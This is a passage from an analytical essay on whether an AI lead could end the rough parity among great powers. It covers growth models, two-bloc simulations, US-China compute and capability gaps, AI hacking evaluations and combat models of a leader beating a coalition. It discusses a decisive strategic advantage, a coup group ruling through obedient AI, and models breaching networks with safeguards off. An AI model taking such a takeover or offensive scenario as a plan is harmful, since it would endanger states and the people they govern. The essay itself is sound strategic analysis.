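The eight case studies cover very few independent systems. Two concern the rise of Rome, and Rome, the Greek states and Persia belonged to overlapping parts of the ancient world. Even if all eight had been fully independent and had ended in hegemony, the true rate of hegemony could be much lower than 100 per cent. With a rate of 69 per cent, eight out of eight would still happen about one time in twenty. If only four of the cases were independent, a rate of 47 per cent would produce the same result about as often. This is enough evidence to refute a claim that balances always form, but too little to estimate how likely one is to last.

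For similar reasons, Europe between 1763 and 1914 is weak evidence that five powers work better than some other number. It is a single case, so nobody can say whether four or seven powers would have done worse. The Chinese system had seven powers when Qin began its reforms and ended with one.

Defining a great power is an equally serious problem. Yan was weaker than its rivals for most of the Warring States period, so an analyst could exclude it and count six great powers instead of seven. Hui follows Levy in counting only wars that involved at least one great power, and acknowledges that this understates how often Qin's victims fought each other, because some of them had already lost that status. Such decisions can change the number of actors counted in a system even when the events are the same. Results that hold under several reasonable definitions, such as the fall of all Qin's rivals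 and the survival of the five European powers, deserve more trust than claims that depend on whether Poland or Yan counts as a great power.

The hardest problem is that technology and organisation change the number of actors and their chances of survival at the same time. Europe had around five hundred independent or nearly independent territories in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Better armies, roads and tax offices helped large states absorb small ones and also made the remaining states harder to conquer. After 1945 the number of leading powers dropped to two and violent state death almost stopped. This pattern is the opposite of what the minimum-actor rule implies, but it proves very little about the effect of numbers because nuclear weapons, the norm against conquest and a rush of newly independent countries arrived in the same years.

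In China, the states lost parity before their number began to fall. Qin's reforms came first, in 356 BC, and its share of territory grew over the next century. By about 257 BC, Qin could match the other six states combined, but all seven still existed. The number of states began to fall only in 230 BC, a generation later.

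## Growth models: could an AI lead end rough parity?

Qin took about a century to grow from one of the weaker Chinese states into a match for its six rivals combined, and it grew partly by conquest. Some researchers think a country that leads in AI could do the same within years and without attacking anyone, because its economy would grow so much faster than its rivals' economies. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any work a human can.

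### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson made the case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots. Those workers produce more output, which pays for more workers, so growth keeps accelerating. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

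Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is always k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies start with outputs of 100 and 150 and grow at first by 3 and 4.5 per cent a year, with each growth rate rising in proportion to output, they produce 250 and 1,500 after 20 years. Two years later, the smaller one produces 294 and the larger one 15,000, or 51 times as much. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the larger one would still produce one and a half times as much as the smaller.

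Taken literally, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output a few months later, so it can only describe a period of acceleration before physical limits slow growth. But a lead can widen greatly without infinite growth. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, a country with 50 per cent more output than another is 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks may be physically possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

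### Trade and the halfway mark

In this form of the argument, the largest economy can outgrow all the others combined even if it starts with far less than half of world output. This holds only if each country grows on its own. When countries trade, they share inputs and inventions, and Davidson argues that the size of the trading bloc determines how fast its members grow.

Trade among the other four countries can determine whether A's share of output rises or falls. Suppose the units in the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 measure output, A has the 120, and each unit adds 0.05 percentage points to a country's growth rate. If the five countries do not trade with one another, A starts with growth of 6 per cent a year and passes half of total output after about seven and a half years. If the other four trade so freely among themselves that they grow like a single economy of 180 units, they start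 at 9 per cent, and A's share falls from 40 to 28 per cent over the same period.

A country can therefore outgrow a united rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output, which is also the threshold for predominance. The trading bloc acts as a balancing coalition, and it may be easier to hold together than a military one because trade usually benefits its members immediately.

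A real bloc would share technology less freely than a single country does. This lowers the leader's threshold below half, just as poor coordination between allied armies does.

Davidson considers it plausible that the leader in AI could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. The United States now produces about a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce more than 70 per cent of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. The analogy is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far short of half.

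An alliance could reach the threshold sooner. Davidson's rounded shares are 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, for a total of 50.5 per cent. On these figures, losing Australia alone, which has the smallest share, would take the alliance below half, so every member is essential in the game-theoretic sense.

### Doing without the rest of the world

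The equation treats output as a single quantity, but a modern economy needs thousands of different products. For example, no country can make advanced chips alone. The machines that print them come from one Dutch company, ASML, and a country cut off from it would have to rediscover much of ASML's technical knowledge.

Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined leader. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced 60 per cent of the total would still produce 60 per cent. It would also recover quickly if growth were as fast as the argument supposes. With output doubling every year, an economy cut to a third would regain its old size in about 19 months. The leader might not need to cut off trade, because it could use the threat of doing so to get a deal that kept it ahead. Davidson finds a gradual separation especially plausible.

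This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units and keeps a quarter of them, while the rest of the world starts with 40 and keeps half. The leader then has 15 units to the rest of the world's 20, and has lost its majority. A country with the best AI but few of the factories that supply its chips could suffer such a loss.

### Copying the leader

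Davidson takes most seriously the objection that others would copy the leader. The leader has to invent each technology, while a follower can read about it, buy it and take it apart, or steal it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power.

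To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. AI can design a robot, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies compete to sell these instructions, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit. A single American company could charge much more, but the robots would still be in Germany and could build the next generation of robots there.

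Davidson thinks two kinds of leader might accept the cost of blocking such sales. One is a small group that has seized power in a coup and runs the state with obedient AI. The other is an American-led alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and extends today's export controls on AI chips. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it makes a concerted effort to prevent copying.

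Whether an AI lead ends rough parity depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with everything else. If engineers need a year to copy a product, they finish one doubling late when the leader's output doubles every year, but twelve doublings late when it doubles every month, and by then the product is probably obsolete. But followers with their own good AI, or access to the leader's, may be able to copy much faster than human engineers.

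The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI changed the world gradually, at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be. He withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars speed up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but the time between them stays at three seconds. The same happens with Davidson's two countries on the same growth path.

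If most new ideas are public, they speed up the leader and its rivals alike, and the lead measured in time shrinks. Suppose a project has secret ideas that everyone else would need three years to match at today's pace. If the general pace of discovery rises tenfold, they need less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending one to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought a company that did 30 per cent of the important research itself could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

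Blocking the flow of ideas could also hurt the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI research as a network in which advances lead to further advances. As with an epidemic, the process sustains itself if the network's reproduction number is above 1. In the paper's scenario of global competition, each bloc's number is below 1 on its own, but transfers between the leading blocs raise the whole network's number to about 1.15.

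For example, suppose each advance leads to 0.8 more in the same bloc and 0.35 in a rival bloc. With two such blocs, each advance leads to 1.15 more in total, so progress accelerates. If the leader cuts all exchange, each bloc falls to 0.8 and progress dies out. Blocking only outgoing ideas doesn't prevent this, because the rival can no longer build on the leader's advances and send the results back. The paper's scenarios are meant to separate mechanisms rather than to describe actual countries. A real leader might be above 1 on its own, but if it isn't, it can't keep its discoveries to itself and also keep accelerating.

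### Whether the winners would stay together

An alliance that outgrew everyone else might not stay united. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the bloc would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people. Anyone invited to join the original 51 might refuse, knowing that almost half the bloc would lose out in the next round.

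This resembles the "next victim" argument for restraint, except that no single member of the bloc is close to predominance. Each member has to fear a majority of its allies, and can't know in advance which allies will form that majority.

People who foresaw this might form a larger bloc rather than none. In *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2007), a ruling coalition must be strong enough to win and safe from groups within it that could break away. Suppose Davidson's 100 people differ very slightly in strength, so that there are no exact ties. Pairs don't last, but three people can stay together, because if two of them threw out the third, the weaker of the two would be next.

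Groups of four, five or six break up because three of their members can outweigh the rest and then stay together. A group of seven lasts because any smaller majority within it would have four to six members and would itself break up. The same reasoning gives 15, 31 and 63 as the next stable sizes. People who think ahead would therefore reject a bloc of 51 and form one of 63. Foresight protects the members of that bloc, but the other 37 people are still excluded.

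Davidson suggests several reasons why the fear of a second round might not stop the first. Members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises they can't break. By Wagner's reasoning, such promises would hurt the losers, because their attackers could then trust each other. Davidson finds two other reasons more convincing. An ideology such as democracy might unite a bloc so closely that no part of it would want to leave. Or one country might outgrow the world by itself, and its government could then stop half of its economy from splitting off.

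Even a huge lead might be temporary, because once the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth slows and others can catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could use its time ahead to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system could keep that share. A country with 60 per cent would increase its share only if arriving first let it claim more than 60 per cent of the solar system, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

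### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's equation leaves copying out, so it can't show when a lead grows in spite of it. The model built by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, for the American research organisation RAND, includes forces that close a lead as well as forces that widen it. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them. The technology gap (x) measures how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap (z) how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap (h) how much more capacity it has to run AI. After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change at the following rates:

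technology: ax + βz

deployment: bz + ρx − τ × (z − h, if positive)

hardware: ch + μy

Here y is the gap in income per person. All gaps are natural logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. If a is negative, for example, the follower catches up in technology through copying and its own research.

The other letters stand for links between the gaps. A bloc that uses AI widely learns how to improve it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If a bloc wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows deployment (τ), and the bloc learns only from the AI it can run. The model assumes AGI can replace human workers completely.

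A lead can feed itself in three ways. The most direct is self-improving AI, which makes a positive, so that a bloc with better AI also improves it faster. Without this, a lead can still grow if the blocs learn from use faster than the follower catches up. When hardware is plentiful, the condition is

βρ > ab.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close at a rate of 20 per cent a year if left alone, so a and b are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below 0.04, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, above 0.04, so the leader pulls away.

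When hardware is scarce, the leader can pull away by spending its extra income on data centres. If capital moves quickly to where it earns most, this happens when βμ > a(c + μ). With a and c at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.02, so β must exceed 0.2. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, even though it might be expected to hold both blocs back.

Sytsma uses the term decisive economic advantage (DEA) for any regime in which such feedback keeps widening the gap. A bloc with a DEA could still be only slightly richer than its rival if the gap started small or grew slowly.

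### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

In about 20 per cent of the runs, the system tended back towards parity. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and how fast capital moved, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the follower's income stands still, that requires the leader's to grow by about 26 per cent a year. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

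Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In nearly all the others, reinvestment in hardware produced the gap. In an article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

None of these shares is a probability that the event will happen. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. About 2,500 runs therefore had self-improving AI, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 per cent. If self-improving AI had appeared in one run in ten and these two rates had stayed the same, about 13 per cent of all runs would have ended in a hundredfold gap, instead of 51 per cent.

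The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on rough assumptions. Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for a bloc's general technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it acted once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures against the leader's supply chains and construction. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the share of extreme cases that the strong version of each policy averted within the 20 years.

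| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on buying ever more hardware, but badly when better AI directly speeds up AI research, because it slows that process without reversing it. Since most extreme cases involved self-improving AI, strong denial averted only about 15 per cent of extreme cases overall. Starting earlier helped, but still averted only about a quarter of the cases with self-improving AI. The 92.8 per cent figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from only about 80 runs.

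The model can't test the minimum-actor rule because it has only two blocs and, as Sytsma notes, leaves out alliance formation. No third country can join the follower or trade with it. In a world with more countries, waiting for a fivefold gap could also mean acting too late. A leader five times as rich as each of four rivals of equal population already has more than half of total output, though with nine such rivals it has only about a third.

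Sytsma adds that a DEA does not imply the power to coerce anyone. Whether a rich leader could defeat its rivals also depends on their weapons, especially nuclear ones.

### How much time extra actors buy

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how the number of actors affects the time a leader needs. Suppose n actors start out equal, the leader grows at a rate g each year and all the others grow at a lower rate f. The leader becomes predominant when it is more than n − 1 times as strong as each rival, which happens after

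ln(n − 1) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + f)) years.

| Yearly growth of leader and rivals | 3 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 10% | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 35% and 10% | 3.4 years | 6.8 years | 10.7 years | 22 years |
| 5% and 3% | 36 years | 72 years | 114 years | 239 years |

Some researchers expect a fully automated economy to grow by around 100 per cent a year. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder used US government records of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that physical output would double roughly every year. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure for robot factories that build more of themselves with current physical technology. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought such estimates showed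 that this growth was possible but were very little evidence of how likely it was.

The second row has a growth advantage of 25 percentage points. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, projected that by 2045 economies where AI agents do 90 per cent or more of the research would be growing at least that much faster than economies that use AI only as a tool.

At the fastest rate, going from five actors to ten delays the leader by only about 16 months, because the leader's advantage multiplies every year. Each doubling in the number of rivals adds the same delay, about 14 months in the first row. At growth rates closer to today's, going from five actors to ten adds 42 years, which is long enough for a new competitor to emerge or for the leader to lose its advantage.

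If the actors start out unequal, the leader's share is the only part of the starting distribution that affects how soon it passes half of world output. A country that starts with a quarter and grows by 100 per cent a year while the others grow by 10 per cent passes half after 1.8 years, whether the other three-quarters belong to three countries or to 190.

If rivals can copy the leader, the length of its head start matters. If they learn to grow as fast as the leader after three years, the leader is by then six times as strong as each of them, which makes it predominant among five actors but not among ten. After a one-year head start, it is less than twice as strong as each rival and could not outweigh even two of them together. The number of actors therefore matters when the head start is neither very short nor very long.

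A single company would need much more time than a country. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of factories and machines, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month while everyone else's stayed the same, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. If it doubled every year, as in the estimates for robot factories, this would take more than eight and a half years. The company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI and stay independent of its government for most of that time.

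These calculations also assume that the rivals do nothing to stop the leader, such as starting a preventive war. With five equal actors and the fastest growth in the table, the leader's share would rise from 20 per cent to 31 per cent after one year and 45 per cent after two. The other four would then have about four months to agree on a war, an embargo or a deal before the leader's share reached 50 per cent.

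## How far apart the AI powers are now

Unlike the actors in those calculations, which start out equal, the real AI powers are far apart. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar" in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three.

### Shares of computing power

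Computing power is the easiest AI resource to count, because nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that a few companies sell. Segal's figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very little.

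Newer estimates are based on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total for all American companies must be higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by how much electricity the chips can draw. The 15 and 11 per cent figures use different measures, so the drop doesn't prove that China has lost ground, but nothing here suggests that it is catching up in hardware. The forecast assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, leaving about 69 per cent for the United States.

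### Why most of the chips are not most of the power

In the 1986 stability theorem, an actor with 75 units out of 100 is predominant, and no other actor is essential. But the theorem's units measure whatever wins wars, and computing power is only part of that. Suppose a state's power is a weighted average of its share of the world's computing power and its share of world output. The United States has about 75 per cent of the first and, on Davidson's figures, 25 per cent of the second. It would then hold more than half of all power only if computing power had more weight than output. That seems unlikely today, when people still do most of the work and fighting. It would be more plausible in an economy that ran on AI and robots.

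Five rival companies also don't act as one. They rent many of their chips to other firms, and Epoch AI points out that the leading AI labs leave a lot of the world's AI computing power unused. Segal sees no settled balance between American AI companies and their government, citing the quarrel between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In China, by contrast, the Communist Party is clearly in command. But Washington would need to call on just over a third of the computing power in the United States to have more than all other countries combined.

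The theorem also assumes that resources are interchangeable, so that any ten units can replace any other ten, but AI hardware is not. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but Stanford University's AI institute reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so at any time about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If the United States received no new chips for a year while everyone else's stock kept growing at that rate, its share would fall from 75 to 48 per cent. The US majority therefore depends on Taiwan, which the theorem would count as a small, dispensable state.

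### How many months China is behind

China is much closer to the United States in model quality than in hardware. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

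The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the company that made them. The average lag since January was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. A Mozilla report also gives a lag of four months for Chinese open-weight models in particular, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

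To measure a lag in months, researchers take the follower's score and look up when the leader reached it. But scores jump from one release to the next, so the leader may never have had exactly that score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Suppose an American model scores 150 in January, the next one scores 158 in May, and a Chinese model scores 151 in June. The Chinese model is five months behind the American model just below it in score, and one month behind the one just above. A straight line drawn between the two American scores puts it about four and a half months behind.

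The estimated gap can change by months depending on the method. Edwards and Emberson found an average difference of eight index points between open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points equals almost seven months, not four. The estimates may differ because progress was faster than the trend in early 2026, or because scores jump between releases. Four to seven months is a fair summary of the evidence.

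Gaps in percentages are harder to interpret. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. When a test has become easy, a small gap in scores can hide a large difference between models. A model that scores 97 per cent is only three points ahead of one that scores 94, but it makes half as many mistakes.

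The lag may also depend on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

### What shrinks the lead and what widens it

An open-weight release lets any country with enough chips run a model without paying to train it. Falling prices help followers too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a country with a thirteenth of the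 leader's budget can afford the leader's current performance a year from now. But the leader's money also buys more, so falling prices spread old abilities without necessarily closing the gap in new ones.

Smuggling may cause the ownership figures to understate what some countries have. PBS News reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a US Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Nobody has a reliable public count of such computers.

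The published lags compare only models that companies have released. OpenAI, for instance, wrote about its Astra model before releasing it, and said then that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. If an American lab keeps its best model to itself for three months and a Chinese lab releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Chinese labs may hold models back too, in which case the two delays partly cancel.

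AI that does AI research could widen the gap. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from the company's own models. Segal expects that the countries behind the two leaders will never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and still take enormous amounts of money and energy to build. But if China is only four to seven months behind the United States, it should have models as good at research as Claude was in August by the spring of 2027, though with far fewer chips to run them on. The outcome then depends, as in the growth models, on how much each side learns from the other.

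It is not yet clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Open-weight models' lag grew by about a month between Epoch AI's two estimates, but AISI found that their lag in hacking had narrowed.

### The case for more AI powers

A third or fourth AI power could also emerge. Bego (2026) argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that the field may become more multipolar. Governments are spending heavily on military AI, and some of that money should help smaller countries build wider AI industries, much as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe also raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the 2024 total. As AI companies move closer to their own governments and armed forces, other countries trust them less and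 want "sovereign" AI that no foreign supplier can switch off.

Finally, Bego argues that investors increasingly doubt the most advanced models will earn back what they cost. If share prices fall, attention could move to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes. Bego distinguishes the race to build the best AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the second and third.

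Kaplan would have welcomed more independent powers, but they would do little to even out computing power. *Compute Forecast* assumes that America will hold 69 per cent of it in 2031, which leaves 31 per cent for China, Europe and everyone else together, however many of them have their own AI. These countries could gain more by controlling something the leader needs, as Taiwan does. Bego mentions that countries are also trying to develop such "chokepoints". Bego leaves artificial general intelligence out of the analysis and assumes fairly steady technical progress over a short period. Bego's paper is therefore a reasonable guide to the AI market of the next year or two, but not much help in understanding a world in which one country's AI suddenly pulls ahead.

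### Whether a few months can be a difference in kind

A lead of four to seven months is small on some measures, but not in hacking. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate, the leading model could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival could.

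But a gradual improvement can turn failure into success if a target is too hard for the older model but not for the newer one. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network, and had left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, so any state could afford such an attack.

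The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. A government that built its own model could also leave the safeguards off, but it could not count on an enemy's network being unmonitored.

Long attacks exaggerate small differences in skill. An easier AISI network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. An attacker with one try at each step and a 90 per cent chance of success each time completes the attack in about 3 per cent of its attempts. With a 99 per cent chance at each step, it completes about 72 per cent. Real models can try again after a mistake, but small differences still add up over many steps. On shorter or more varied tasks, the newer model's advantage looks less absolute. *Assessing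 GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in one set, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

AISI reported that a model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of its ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the much harder network seven months later. China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and a country that far behind would have had a model about as capable as Mythos Preview in November. It could sometimes have taken over a weakly defended network while the leader was reliably taking over a hardened one. AISI cautions that its estimate of the open-weight lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, so the real gap in hacking could be longer.

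The attacks now under way are much less advanced. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attacks with AI had risen markedly since September, partly because capable open models are cheap. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A week later, the agency responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it warned that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

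The two statements are compatible, because most attackers in November used models weaker than Astra, and good practice had not kept Astra out of Zero Energy. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, many more attackers could have Astra's abilities by the middle of 2027. Until then, the few who have such a model could enter networks nobody else can, unless defenders use AI to close the gaps first. A leader would gain a lasting advantage over other states only by doing something in those months that its rivals could not undo once they caught up.

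## Could an AI leader defeat everyone else combined?

A leader that wanted to turn a head start of a few months into lasting dominance might have to fight for it. In the 1986 model only resources count, but the outcome of a real war also depends on how good each side's forces are and whether the leader's enemies fight together.

### What it takes to beat a coalition

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out equations for how two forces wear each other down. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains the best known, the square law. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, a side that doubles its numbers fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Its fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The stronger side wins, and its remaining strength is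 the difference between the two sides' initial strengths.

Suppose a leader and its four rivals have 100 units each. If the rivals fight together, their 400 units have 16 times the strength of 100 equally good ones, so the leader's units must be more than 16 times as good for it to win. If the leader can fight the rivals one at a time, each war uses up only as much of its strength as 100 rival units have, so its units need to be just over four times as good.

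| How the four rivals fight | How many times better the leader's units must be | Share of its force left if they are 20 times better |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 16 | 45% |
| Three together, then one alone | 10 | 71% |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 8 | 77% |
| One at a time | 4 | 89% |

A narrow victory would leave the leader with almost no army, and so without a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). To keep 90 per cent of its force, the leader would need units about 84 times as good as its rivals' if they fought as a coalition, or 21 times as good if it fought them one by one.

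Under the square law, a country gains more from adding units than from improving them by the same proportion. If all units are equally good and each of the four rivals has 100, the leader needs more than 400 to beat them together, but just over 200 is enough to beat them one at a time. If the leader also started with 100 and its robot factories doubled its forces every year while its rivals' forces stayed the same size, it would have 200 units after one year and 400 after two.

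Real battles don't follow the square law closely. When forces fire into an area without aiming at particular targets, strength rises in proportion to numbers, and the leader needs units four times as good whether or not its rivals unite. MacKay thinks this may also describe the early stages of a fight between a small, technologically superior force and a much larger one, because the larger side offers plenty of targets but can't take advantage of its numbers. One analysis of many past battles found that numbers mattered even less. By its figures, the leader would need units only 2.6 times as good to beat the united coalition, but four times as good to beat its members separately. But other battles give very different figures, and MacKay concludes that such formulas are little use for predicting a particular battle.

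The figure of 16 is an illustration and may well be too high for AI weapons. Rivals that share intelligence and attack together should still usually do better than rivals that fight one at a time, as Qin's neighbours mostly did.

### The case that AI could be decisive

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, would have a DSA in Bostrom's sense. On this view, AI speeds up both weapons research and AI research, so the leader keeps getting further ahead. The leader might then develop missile defences that stop a nuclear attack, cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or huge swarms of coordinated drones. Automated industry could produce these weapons in large numbers. Eventually the leader could disarm all its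 rivals cheaply and at little risk to itself.

AI would also help the leader coordinate better than its opponents. The leader could copy its best AI pilot or planner as many times as its chips allowed and put all its machines under a single command, while its opponents would still have separate armies and governments.

In 2025 the AI company Conjecture built a model of the race between the superpowers. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development and that access to the best AI largely determines who prevails. It also assumes that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Under these assumptions, the superpowers put heavy state support behind a race to superintelligence, which ends in one of three ways:

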